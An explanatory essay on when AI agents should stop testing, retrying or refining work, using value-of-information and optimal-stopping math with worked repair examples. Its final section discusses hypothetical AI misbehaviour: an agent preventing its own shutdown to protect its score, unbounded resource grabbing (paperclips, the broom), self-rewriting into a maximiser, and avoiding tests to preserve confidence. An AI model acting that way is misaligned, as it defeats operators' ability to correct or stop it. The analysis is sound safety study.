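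It is also a mistake for an agent to investigate whatever it is most uncertain about. Tuisov proves that choosing the most informative step can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the value available. Suppose the agent has two open questions about its repair. One is which of two wordings the user prefers for a log message. The chances are even, and a wrong guess costs $1. The other is whether the repair locks out users who have two accounts. The agent thinks there is a 5% chance that it does, and missing this would cost $150. The first answer carries one bit of information and the second carries less than a third of a bit, but settling the first question is worth 50 cents and settling the second is worth $7.50. Tuisov also shows that when the possible loss has a limit, a step that reveals almost nothing relevant to the decision can't be worth much.

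All these figures depend on the agent's starting belief, so an overconfident agent can follow the rule correctly and still stop too early. If the agent in the example assigned a probability of 0.98 to its repair being correct, perfect information would seem to be worth only $3, and it would submit without testing. If such repairs are actually correct 70% of the time, it would have skipped a test worth $28.50 after its cost.

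### When looking one step ahead is not enough

Suppose instead that the first test had failed. The agent's belief drops from 0.7 to about 0.13, so handing over is better than submitting. Even if one more test passed, the belief would rise only to about 0.41, and the agent would still hand over. The one-step calculation therefore gives this test a value of zero, and an agent relying on that calculation hands over immediately.

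That is a mistake because two passes in a row would raise its belief to about 0.77, enough to submit. The table compares plans in which the agent tests up to a set number of times, submits if every test passes, and hands over at the first failure. The expected cost rises slowly because most runs end after one test.

| Plan after a first failure | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
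| One more test | $0 | $4.00 | −$4.00 |
| Up to two | $6.25 | $5.18 | $1.07 |
| Up to three | $9.87 | $5.78 | $4.08 |
| Up to four | $10.16 | $6.25 | $3.91 |

The best of these plans allows up to three more tests, although the first is worthless by itself. More flexible plans, which allow for mixed results, could do better.

The same shortcut also undervalued the second test when the first had passed. The second test is worth $5.30 only if the agent would hand over after failing it. But after that failure, a third test would be worth about $21, so the second test was worth more than the table showed.

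Hay and colleagues observe that the one-step rule tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change the agent's mind. They prove that this is the only kind of mistake it makes, since the best policy continues whenever the rule does. They also prove that stopping is correct if the rule would also stop in every state the agent could reach by continuing. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) shows that the rule is also optimal when each computation improves the decision less than the one before. The paper's example of a case where this condition fails is an emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. One simulation may not give enough confidence to call off the evacuation, but two might.

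The number of steps available can also change which step to take first. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a robot facing a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. The robot gains 2 points by descending a staircase and 1 by jumping a hole, but the wrong move destroys it, so it has to be certain before it moves. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because a "yes" would mean the gap is a staircase. If it has time for two, it should first drop a small object and listen. This test can't identify the gap by itself, since a sound could mean a staircase or a hole, and silence could mean a hole or a canyon. But the robot can use the result to choose its next test, which raises its expected score from 1/3 to 5/12.

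One remedy is to look further ahead, using the full recursion for as many steps as the agent can compute. But the number of possible futures grows quickly with each step, especially if there are many kinds of step to choose from.

Valuing steps in blocks takes less computation. The plans in the second table are blocks, and an agent could treat "up to three more tests, ending at the first failure" as a single step with its own gain and cost. Hay and colleagues developed a version of this, called the blinkered policy, for choosing between several options. An agent using it considers any number of further computations about one option at a time and ignores the possibility of switching between options. In simulations with 25 options, the blinkered policy clearly did better than every other method they compared. The one-step rule stalled because the agent soon reached a point where no single computation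 could change its choice.

Sezener and Dayan define the value of a whole sequence of computations. They calculate an action's value under two extreme assumptions, that the agent will do no more computing after it and that the agent will resolve all its uncertainty, and show that the action's value under any fixed sequence of further computations lies between the two. In their example, one room has two boxes and another has five, each containing an unknown amount of money. The player picks a room and then opens one box. The rooms are equally good if the player must choose a box blind, but the room with five is better if the player can look inside the boxes first. An agent that ignores its later chances to look will value the rooms equally.

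### The cost of deciding whether to think

An agent needs extra computation to calculate the value of each step. It could first calculate whether that computation is worthwhile, but this would take computation too, and so on without end. Horvitz warned in a footnote of "infinite analytical regress" unless designers limit the effort that goes into such decisions.

Sezener (2018) argues in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* that perfect control over thinking will often be worse than no control, because a good reasoner may reach the same answer without it and with less computation. A moderate amount of control can be better than either extreme. In the repair example, a calculation that can save a $4 test is worth doing if it costs a fraction of a cent, but not if it costs $5.

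Conitzer and Sandholm show how hard it can be to control reasoning perfectly. They study three problems that most systems for controlling reasoning would have to solve in some form.

- In one, an agent divides its thinking time between several tasks. Their example is a newspaper company that has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, it does best by working on two of the cities, which saves 2.5 units. With six hours, it should drop both and spend all its time on the remaining city, which saves 4. The problem is NP-complete even if the company can predict exactly what each hour of computing will achieve.
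- In another, an agent decides which of its options to evaluate before choosing one, like a robot deciding where to test for metals before it digs. This is NP-hard even if each option allows only one simple test.
- The third is the problem of the robot at the gap, which has to choose tests to find out what situation it is in. This is NP-hard even if each test has only one possible answer in each situation, and PSPACE-hard in general.

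In practice, "NP-hard" means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard, and most computer scientists believe they are harder.

These results cover the hardest cases, and many real cases are easier. Conitzer and Sandholm note that the first problem becomes tractable if returns to thinking always diminish, but they add that this is often untrue because many algorithms make no progress during setup. The repair example is easy because it has only one kind of test, so the agent only has to count passes and failures. Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend their results as an argument against controlling thought by its expected value. They suggest several ways forward, including methods that are approximately optimal and always fast.

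According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), recent studies have mostly used greedy or approximate solutions, small problems, or both. Even a crude approximation can be useful. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) found the one-step assumption "untenable in general", but they used it in a program that plays the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search method that judged positions in the same way, and it examined far fewer positions.

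Hay and colleagues had a similar result with the game of Go. Their program stopped simulating games when a quick upper estimate of another simulation's value fell below a fixed threshold, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves. With an allowance of 10,000 simulations per move on a small board, it won 64% of its games against a version that used a standard method. Each simulation the program ran left one fewer for later moves, and an agent with a fixed token budget for several tasks faces much the same tradeoff.

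Two quick calculations often make a longer one unnecessary. If the one-step value of a test exceeds its cost, Hay and colleagues' theorem guarantees that continuing is right. If the value of perfect information is below the cost of the cheapest step, the agent should stop. It has to look further ahead only when neither condition holds. In the repair example, the first calculation shows that the agent should continue at the start and after one pass, and the second shows that it should stop after two passes. After a first failure, one more test is worth nothing alone, but perfect information is worth about $12.70, so a longer calculation is worth considering.

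Callaway and colleagues use the same two quantities to estimate the value of a computation. They take a weighted average of the one-step value and the value of perfect information and subtract a multiple of the cost. Their program learns the weights by trial and error before the agent has to use them. They tested the method on a task in which an agent gathers evidence for a yes-or-no prediction and decides when to stop. Its score was never more than about 5% below the best possible, and it beat the one-step rule by an average of 20%. (A later section covers language models trained in a related way.)

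The other way to avoid the regress is to do the calculation in advance. Horvitz proposes storing policies for common, important or urgent situations. A designer could work through the repair example once and give the agent a short table of what to do after each combination of passes and failures. The agent would then have nothing to calculate during a run, and the designer's work would serve every repair that uses the table. The table would need updating when the figures change. If the code changed so much that the test began to pass 90% of wrong repairs, the first test would add only about $1 to the expected value, but an agent following the old table would still pay $4 for it.

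## When to stop retrying or improving a result

An agent that has a result it could submit can often produce another by retrying the repair or revising its draft. Unlike the tests in the previous section, which could only change what the agent believed about its repair, another attempt can produce a better result. The agent has to weigh how much it might still improve on its best result against the time and other resources that would take. In many simple cases, it should stop once a result reaches a fixed score.

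### Working backwards from the last attempt

Suppose the repaired login works but is slow, and an agent is writing faster versions of it. A speed test scores each version, and each point is worth $1 to the user. Each new version is equally likely to score 20, 60 or 100, whatever the earlier ones scored. Writing and testing a version costs $15, and the agent may write at most three. It saves them all, so it can submit the best.

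The recursion from the previous section again takes the better of stopping now and paying for one more step:

$$V_k(x) = \max\big\{x,\ \mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}(\max(x, X))] - c\big\}$$

Here $x$ is the best score after $k$ versions, $X$ is the unknown score of the next version, and $c$ is the cost of producing that version. The agent has to stop after three versions, so $V_3(x) = x$. Working backwards from this point is called dynamic programming.

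Suppose the agent has written two versions and the better one scores 20. After a third, its best score would be 20, 60 or 100, which averages 60. Subtracting the $15 cost of the third version leaves $45, which is more than the $20 it has now, so it should write the third version. If its best score is 60, a third version would raise the average to 73.3, or $58.30 after the cost, which is less than the $60 it has now, so it should stop.

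The values after one version can then be calculated from the values after two. If an agent's first version scores 20, making a second will leave it in a position worth $45, $60 or $100. These average $68.30, or $53.30 after subtracting the $15 cost.

| Best score so far | Value after one version | Value after two | Value after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $53.30 (continue) | $45 (continue) | $20 (must stop) |
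| 60 | $60 (stop) | $60 (stop) | $60 (must stop) |
| 100 | $100 (stop) | $100 (stop) | $100 (must stop) |

One more step back, the whole project is worth about $56 before the agent writes anything.

The table is small because only the best score matters. In *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of an online text, the mathematician Thomas Ferguson warns that the method soon becomes impractical when the agent has to remember every result. In his example, 20 results with ten possible values each would produce 10²⁰ histories.

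### When looking one step ahead is enough

The agent in the table stops at 60 whether it could write one more version or two. It would have made the same choices using the one-step look-ahead rule from the previous section, which compares stopping now with taking one more step and then stopping.

As Hay and colleagues found for computations, stopping on this rule is correct if the rule would also call for stopping at every later step, whatever happened in between. With a fixed maximum number of steps, the proof works backwards from the last decision, where the rule is exact because only one step remains. At an earlier decision where the rule calls for stopping now and at every later step, an agent that continued would do best to take one step and then stop. But the rule calls for stopping now only if taking that step would be no better. If there is no maximum, the result needs further conditions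 to exclude some unusual cases.

This condition often holds when returns diminish. In *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, Hansen and Zilberstein (2001) prove that it holds when quality never falls, the expected improvement doesn't grow as quality rises, and each further unit of delay reduces the result's usefulness by at least as much as the last. Keeping the best draft so far also helps satisfy the condition. If new drafts are equally good on average, the next one is expected to improve on the best score by less as that score rises.

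Ferguson's chapter applies the rule to proofreading, and the same calculation works for an agent reviewing code. Suppose the number of bugs in a program follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, with a mean of 20. Each review costs $2 and has a 50% chance of catching each remaining bug, and each missed bug costs $5. The fifth review should find about 0.6 bugs, worth $3.10, and the sixth about 0.3, worth $1.60, so the agent should stop after five.

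In this model, the best rule is a fixed number of reviews, because the number of bugs left doesn't depend on the number found so far. This assumes each review has an independent chance of catching each bug. The repeated runs that Paina and colleagues studied tended to miss the same bugs, so later reviews by the same AI model would find fewer than this calculation predicts.

The one-step rule also stops too early when the net value of the work has to fall before it rises. Suppose the current login is worth $60, and a redesign worth $100 would take two steps at $10 each. After one step the redesign doesn't run yet, so the agent could only submit the old version, for a net $50. After two steps it could submit the redesign for a net $80. An agent following the one-step rule compares $60 with $50 and stops. It could avoid this mistake by valuing the two steps together, but it would have to recognise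 in advance that the redesign needs both.

### The score worth accepting

Now suppose that a draft can score anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and that each draft costs 2 points. If the agent's best score is $z$, the chance that the next draft beats it is $(100-z)/100$. A draft that does beat it will do so by $(100-z)/2$ on average. Multiplying these gives the expected improvement, and the agent should be indifferent when this equals the cost:

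$$\frac{(100-z)^2}{200} = 2$$

The solution is $z = 80$. This is the reservation value, the lowest score at which the agent should accept a draft and stop. One draft in five scores above 80, so the agent will write five drafts on average.

| Cost per draft | Reservation value | Average number of drafts | Average accepted score | Average score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 90 |
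| 2 | 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 8 | 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 60 |

Cutting the cost of a draft to a quarter halves the distance between the reservation value and a perfect score. The last column matches the second because the reservation value also equals the value of the whole search when the supply of similar drafts is unlimited.

Economists knew this result for identical options. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, extended it to options that differ in cost and in what they might yield. Weitzman imagined Pandora facing a row of closed boxes, each with a fee for opening it and an unknown reward. She can keep only one reward. Each box has its own reservation value $z_i$, which solves

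$$c_i = \mathbb{E}[\max(X_i - z_i,\ 0)]$$

where $c_i$ is the fee and $X_i$ the reward. She should open the box with the highest reservation value first, and stop when the best reward so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

Ranking options by reservation value can reverse the intuitive order. In Weitzman's example, a company can research two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to research and will save 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Alpha is cheaper, safer and better on average. But ignoring the interest and delays in Weitzman's version, alpha's reservation value is 70 and omega's is 140. Starting with omega yields 78 on average, against 75 for starting with alpha. If omega fails, the company can still turn to alpha, so only omega's high outcomes affect the order.

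When an attempt either succeeds or fails, the reservation value becomes $z = R - c/p$, where $R$ is the value of success, $p$ is its probability, and $c$ is the cost of the attempt. Suppose repairing a fault is worth $100. A quick patch costs $2 and works 40% of the time, and a rewrite costs $12 and works 80% of the time. Their reservation values are $95 and $85, so the agent should try the patch first and move on to the rewrite if the patch fails.

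The reservation value doesn't depend on what the agent has already spent. With a cost of 2 points, an agent has an 11% chance of writing ten drafts that all score below 80, and if it is right about the odds, it should write an eleventh. In practice, ten poor drafts may also be evidence that the task is harder than the agent assumed. (A later section covers tasks that may be impossible.)

Weitzman assumed that the searcher knows the odds and that one reward reveals nothing about the others. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation values remain optimal under many ways of learning the odds during the search. Researchers have since applied this search model to language models that generate several answers to one prompt. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each answer as a box with a known cost but unknown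 odds, and notes that no stopping rule can guarantee a bounded loss for every distribution of scores. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, update an estimate of the distribution after each answer and stop when the expected gain from another answer is less than its cost. Their method used up to 80% fewer answers while maintaining quality.

Pandora also has to open a box before taking its contents, whereas an agent can usually submit a draft without scoring it, which saves the effort of checking. Doval (2017) found in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* that this option can change both the order of the search and when it should end.

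### When rejected options are lost

In the secretary problem, the best-known stopping problem, an employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order and must make a final decision to accept or reject each one on the spot. The employer can rank the applicants seen so far and wants only the very best. The optimal strategy is to reject roughly the first 37% and then accept the first applicant who is better than all the earlier ones. This finds the best applicant about 37% of the time. With ten applicants, the employer rejects the first three and succeeds about 40% of the time.

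This rule seldom suits an agent that saves its drafts, because the agent can submit the best one. If it wrote ten drafts and followed the rule, there would be a 30% chance that the best was among the first three, in which case it would reject every later draft and submit the tenth, however poor. The rule also uses only rankings, while an agent often has scores, and it gives no credit for finding the second-best draft, which may be almost as good.

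Losing earlier options matters most when the number of attempts is limited. Suppose an agent can write up to three drafts, each scoring uniformly from 0 to 100, and loses 2 points for every draft it writes. If it saves its drafts, it should keep writing until one scores at least 80 or it runs out of attempts, then submit the best. Its expected result is about 69.8 after deductions. If each new draft overwrites the last, it should accept a first draft above about 59.5 or a second above 48, for an expected result of about 65.7. With unlimited drafts, saving them makes no difference, because the agent keeps writing until a draft reaches 80 and never needs an earlier one.

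Some options do disappear, such as a ticket price or a free slot on a shared computer. Even then, an agent that knows the distribution of prices should use a threshold based on their values, as in the three-draft example, rather than the 37% rule.

An agent can also lose good work by editing its only copy. Ferguson's chapter describes a burglar who gains a certain amount on average from each burglary but loses everything if caught. Similarly, suppose each edit has a 2% chance of ruining the whole file and otherwise adds $5 of value on average. The one-step rule is optimal here if edits that don't ruin the file never reduce its value. Under that rule, the agent should stop when the work is worth 0.98 × $5 / 0.02 = $245, because the expected loss from another edit then equals the expected gain. With a 10% chance of ruin, it should stop at $45. Saving a copy before each edit removes this reason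 to stop, provided the agent can tell when an edit has ruined the file. Saved copies would also protect the correct repairs that Cim and colleagues saw agents later break.

### Monitoring quality during a run

Before language models, computer scientists studied the same choice in anytime algorithms, which give a usable answer whenever they are stopped and tend to give a better one the longer they run. A route planner, for example, can start with any route and keep shortening it. A performance profile records how the quality of the answer usually grows with running time. A probabilistic profile is a table, built from many earlier runs, of how likely each level of quality is after each amount of time.

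With such a table, a designer can choose the best running time before the program starts. Hansen and Zilberstein note that this works well if progress is predictable, but that otherwise it is better to monitor the program as it runs. Their dynamic performance profile gives the probability of moving from the current quality to each possible quality after a given amount of additional running time. A designer can work backwards through this profile to produce a policy that specifies whether to stop at each combination of quality and time. The policy can be computed in advance, like the stored policies Horvitz proposed.

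Suppose half of all runs score 90 after one minute and the other half score only 50. A second minute raises the fast runs to 92 and the slow ones to 80, but each minute used subtracts 10 points. Stopping every run after one minute yields 60 points on average, and stopping every run after two yields 66. Checking the score after one minute and continuing only the slow runs yields 70, before any penalty for the check itself. The check is therefore worthwhile if that penalty is less than 4 points.

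Hansen and Zilberstein include this cost in a second kind of policy. At each check, the policy specifies how much longer the program should run and whether to then check again or stop. A program might therefore run for a long time before its first check and then check often when a decision is close.

Quality can also be hard to measure during a run. Hansen and Zilberstein give the example of a program searching for the shortest tour of a set of cities. The program can measure its current tour but not the shortest possible one. If its current tour has length 260, it could still improve a lot if the shortest possible length is 100, but very little if it is 250. An agent revising an essay has the same problem because it can't measure how good the essay could become.

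### Refinement loops

*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) applies optimal stopping to language models that revise their own code. A model writes a program, software tests it, and the model receives the score and tries again. A program scores 0 if it fails its tests and up to 1 if it passes, depending on how much time and memory it uses. The loop keeps the best program, so the recorded score never falls.

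Three models (Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1) worked for ten rounds on each of 50 tasks from EffiBench, a set of programming problems for measuring efficiency. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while cost grew steadily. The average round cost between a quarter of a cent and one cent, depending on the model.

From these runs they estimated how the next score depends on the current best. The estimates had two properties, which the proof treats as exact:

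- A higher current score never leads to a lower next score on average.
- The expected improvement never grows as the current score rises.

They also assume that value is proportional to the score and that every round costs the same, and they prove that the best policy is then to stop at a score threshold that is the same in every round. The argument resembles the one for the one-step rule. Since the recorded score cannot fall, an agent that reaches the threshold will stay at or above it, so continuing would only mean running one more round and then stopping. The threshold is therefore the score at which the expected gain from one more round equals its cost. It serves as a reservation value for drafts that build on earlier ones.

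Hammar and colleagues computed thresholds for four values of a perfect score and tested them on 50 new tasks. In all 12 combinations of model and value, the threshold gave a higher average result after costs than any fixed number of rounds from one to six. It also beat an existing adaptive method. They chart these gains but give no overall percentage. Among the fixed numbers, fewer rounds worked better when a good program was worth little. At the lowest setting, a perfect score was worth one cent, the price of a single round with Haiku 4.5.

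The threshold does not depend on how many rounds have failed. A model that keeps scoring 0 because the task is too hard for it would continue to the ten-round limit, unless the threshold was low enough to stop it immediately. A rule that also accounted for repeated failures could stop sooner on such tasks.

#### Stopping when the text settles

Many drafts have no objective score, so some designers stop a loop when the text stops changing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) gives some support for this: when models repeatedly revised scientific abstracts, they made most edits in the first few rounds, and the text then fluctuated only slightly. But not every loop settles. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote a prompt to improve it, and about 30% of the distinct words in a typical version were new, even when nothing had gone wrong with the previous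 version.

A model may also stop revising when its answer is still not good enough. In *RefineBench* (2025), most models stopped refining their own answers after three or four turns on average, but the best of them still met the benchmark's standard on fewer than 32% of tasks by the fifth turn.

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested a rule that stops revision when the meaning of the drafts has nearly stopped changing. One agent writes an answer, a second criticises it, and the first revises it, for up to six rounds. A program converts each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the distance between consecutive lists. The loop stops when two distances in a row are below 0.06. A fuller version also has a model score each draft, and it can also stop when the score fails to rise or the critic approves.

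The test used 60 questions from HotpotQA, which require a reader to combine facts from several documents. Shrivastava generated all six drafts for each question once and then applied every stopping rule to the same drafts, so differences between the rules couldn't come from random variation in the drafts. The six-round loop averaged 0.670 out of 1.

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Score, compared with six rounds |
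|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the first draft | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always stop after three rounds | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop when the meaning settles | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Fuller version, with a judge | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Pick the highest-scoring draft | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The 38% saving is real, but the simpler rule of stopping after three rounds saved more tokens at about the same score, and submitting the first draft saved the most. The fuller version stopped earlier than the rule based on meaning, but judging every draft used more tokens than the skipped rounds saved. Hansen and Zilberstein's second policy addresses this problem. Waiting for the critic's approval alone saved nothing because every run went to six rounds.

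The results also don't establish that stopping once an answer's meaning stops changing is harmless. Shrivastava tested whether the loss in quality was confidently below 0.02. The rule failed because the scores varied too much, while submitting the first draft passed. But HotpotQA answers are short and a good first draft is often enough, so longer work might benefit more from revision.

Shrivastava proves that the loop always ends, but this follows from the six-round limit and would hold even if the drafts were random. There is no proof that the drafts converge or that a settled draft is good. An earlier version of the project claimed that the drafts must converge, but Shrivastava withdrew the claim. The distances shrank on average, but they shrank at every step in only about 5% of runs.

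### When the scores are wrong

The last row of Shrivastava's table seems to show that a much better draft usually exists and that the difficulty is finding it. Some of that gap may come from errors in the judging, because the draft with the highest of six scores tends to be one the judge overrated. If all six drafts were equally good, and the judge's errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.09, picking the highest score would still produce a gap of about 0.11. A second judge's scores for the chosen drafts would show how much of the gap is real.

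Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies it in loops where models improve their own work. It affects any rule that treats scores as exact. In the earlier example, drafts score from 0 to 100 and the agent loses 2 points for each draft. If the judge's score is correct only half the time and is otherwise a random number from the same range, the distribution of scores doesn't change. The agent therefore still stops at the first score of at least 80, after five drafts on average, with an average score of 90. But the true average quality of the accepted drafts is only 70, halfway between 90 and the overall average of 50. After the deduction for drafts, the agent averages 60 points instead of the expected 80, and 40% of the drafts it accepts have a true quality below 80.

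An agent that knew how unreliable the judge was would treat a score of $s$ as an estimated quality of $25 + s/2$. Applying the reservation formula to these estimates gives a cutoff of about 61, which corresponds to a judged score of about 72. The agent should therefore accept a lower score, because retrying for a higher one partly selects for judging errors in its favor. This improves its average result only slightly, from 60 to about 61. In this example, the noise does more harm by making the agent badly overestimate the quality of its submission.

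A checker's errors can do much more damage when good answers are rare. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model wrote 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and a checker picked one. A single answer was right 21% of the time. With a perfect checker, the chosen answer was right 77% of the time. Randomly reversing 10% of the checker's verdicts lowered this to 53%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 29%. The most common answer, chosen without a checker, was right 46% of the time. If only one of the 32 answers is right, a checker that is wrong 10% of the time will approve about three wrong ones.

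Saving the highest-scoring draft can make a scoring error permanent. If a draft worth 60 receives a score of 95, the agent will keep it over better drafts accurately scored at 85, and may stop because of it. The loop that Hammar and colleagues studied has this weakness in principle, since its recorded score can only rise. Their scores come from running code, so they are probably more reliable than a model's opinion of an essay, but one unusually fast run could still end the loop too early.

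Scoring promising drafts again is a good remedy, and it needn't take much computation. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) describes experiments on choosing among proposed repairs to failed agent runs. In one set of simulated household tasks, a signal that took little computation first narrowed the candidates, and the agent then tried each remaining one ten more times. This came within 0.009 of the result of testing every candidate fully, while using only 19% as many trial runs. The method failed when the first stage was poor. One weak filter kept the best candidate in only 22% of cases, compared with 81% for a better filter.

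The second score should come from a new measurement, such as a different judge or a repeated speed test, because a judge that repeats its error adds no information. If the agent reports a score to the user, it should report the second one, because it chose the draft partly for its high first score.

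## Goals that never give a reason to stop

In the earlier drafting example, an agent that lost 2 points for each draft stopped once a draft scored at least 80. Without that penalty, the same formula would have set the threshold at 100, a score almost no draft reaches, and the agent would have kept writing. The same is true of an agent whose only goal is to maximize its chance of success. It can nearly always find something else to check, and if checking carries no penalty, it has no reason to stop.

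### The paperclip quota and the broom

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more capable than people. Bostrom imagines a factory AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. He argues that limiting the goal to exactly a million paperclips would not solve the problem, because a reasonable AI "never assigns exactly zero probability" to having failed. It may have miscounted, so counting again has a higher expected value than stopping. Building better counting equipment may have a higher value still. Bostrom calls this kind of growth "infrastructure profusion".

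Rewording the quota changes what the agent does but doesn't make it stop. An agent told to make at least a million paperclips can keep making spares in case some are faulty, and one told to make exactly a million can keep recounting them.

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, describes a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. The goal seems modest because the broom gets no reward for extra water, but even when it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to raise that probability slightly. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so the broom keeps fetching pails.

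Bostrom and Soares are both concerned with future systems that could do enormous damage this way, but the same reasoning could lead a much less powerful agent, such as one repairing a login, to run tests all night.

### What one more check is worth

Suppose a finished task is worth $V$, and one more action would raise the probability that it is finished from 0.999 to 0.9999. The gain is $0.0009V$, or 9 cents for a $100 repair. This is small but positive, so an agent with free actions should continue. If an action costs $c$ and raises the probability from $p$ to $p'$, the agent should take it only when

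$$(p' - p)\,V > c$$

The table assumes that each round of checking, including a repair of anything the agent finds, removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt.

| Probability before | Probability after | Gain on a $100 repair | If a round is free | If a round costs 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 90 cents | Continue | Continue |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 9 cents | Continue | Continue |
| 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.9 cents | Continue | Stop |

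Once the agent reaches 0.999, all later rounds together can add at most 10 cents. If rounds are free, the agent keeps running them anyway, because each one adds something.

In this example, a very small cost is enough to end the checking, even when the stakes are much higher. If the repair were worth $1 billion instead of $100, an agent paying 1 cent per round would run only seven more rounds. The worrying cases are therefore those where the agent assigns no cost to its actions, or where a large and harmful action would remove doubt that small checks can't.

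The gain also depends on whether the agent can act on what it finds. If its remaining tests couldn't change its decision, it would gain nothing by continuing. But if those tests used no time or resources, it would lose nothing either, and maximising expected value wouldn't determine whether it should stop. The paperclip AI can replace a missing paperclip and the broom can add water, so for them the gain stays positive.

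### A finite target does not supply the cost

A bounded utility function, which puts a ceiling on how good any outcome can be, does not guarantee that an agent will have a reason to stop. Suppose a broom's goal is to fill a cauldron, and it scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. Its expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. If the broom is never quite certain that the cauldron is full, it always has room to raise that probability.

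A ceiling limits $V$ but doesn't change $c$. Cutting the value of the repair from $100 to $1 shrinks the gain in the second row of the table from 9 cents to 0.09 cents, which is still above zero. Soares adds that a system with a bounded overall goal can still have unbounded parts. For example, a subprocess that tries to make the system's memory use as efficient as possible could run without limit even if the main goal were harmless.

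For the agent to have a reason to stop, continuing must use up something else that its objective counts, such as money for tokens and electricity or time for other work. An agent with a queue of ten repairs has a reason to stop checking one of them, because the other nine are waiting. Time limits can also help. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil make large investments in infrastructure less attractive. If the goal is a full cauldron at noon, nothing the broom does after noon can affect its success, but before noon it still has a reason to use every pail it can find.

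A cost that covers only the agent's own expenses will often be too low. Suppose another test on the live login service costs the agent 1 cent in fees but locks out some users, costing them $2. If the test is worth 9 cents, the agent will run it, even though its total cost is $2.01. Soares blames the broom's behaviour partly on this kind of omission, since Mickey's scoring function leaves out other things Mickey cares about. A developer can add to $c$ only the harms they think of, and a capable agent may find actions with harms nobody anticipated.

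The developer also can't assume that somebody will switch the agent off. An agent that maximises its expected score has a reason to prevent a shutdown if it can predict that the shutdown would lower that score. One possible fix is to give it the same expected score whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. Soares explains that the agent would then act as if a press were impossible. It wouldn't tamper with the button, but it might approve a software update that deleted the button's code as useless. As of 2017, Soares knew of no design that let operators change the agent's goal, gave the agent no incentive to influence whether they did, and gave it a reason to preserve their ability to do so.

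### Accepting what is good enough

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people, who have limited time and information, set a standard and accept an option that meets it instead of looking for the best one. Economists call this satisficing. An agent that stops at a reservation value also accepts the first good-enough draft, but its threshold comes from comparing the expected gain from another draft with the resources it would take. Simon's standard needn't come from that comparison, so an agent could use one even if its actions took no resources. For example, it might stop as soon as it was 99% sure that a repair had worked.

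In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) argues that satisficing is less safe than it looks. Armstrong's satisficer values each paperclip equally and is content with an expected total of 9, so it can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. But this standard doesn't restrict how the agent reaches that total, and an agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips will meet it at least as well as one that settles for less. If the satisficer can rewrite its own program, turning itself into a maximiser may therefore be an easy way to meet the standard.

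A commenter called BruceyB described a case where a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. An agent on a game show wants an expected 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether it gets 8 paperclips or goes to a second stage, where it can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. A satisficer would accept the 9 because 9 is enough, so its expected total before the toss is only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for 10, which brings the expected total to 9. An agent that chose its whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting itself, but it would be acting as a maximiser would.

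Several commenters objected that a satisficer already above its standard has no reason to change. That seems right, and Armstrong's inequality doesn't prove otherwise. It shows that becoming a maximiser is permissible, and the danger is greatest when the agent is below its standard and its other options are difficult. Part of the disagreement is also about what "good enough" means:

- If the agent needs a high enough expected number of paperclips, it can stop, but it may accept odd gambles. One commenter noted that a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of ten, so it would satisfy an agent that wants nine.
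- If the agent gets no credit for paperclips beyond the ninth and maximises its expected credit, it will refuse that gamble. But it is then a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and it will go on counting.
- If the agent must keep its estimate above the standard in future, it may do best to stop looking. A commenter pointed out that an agent which blinds itself never receives bad news.

The last of these would be a serious fault in a repair agent, because the agent could keep its confidence at 99% by never running another test.

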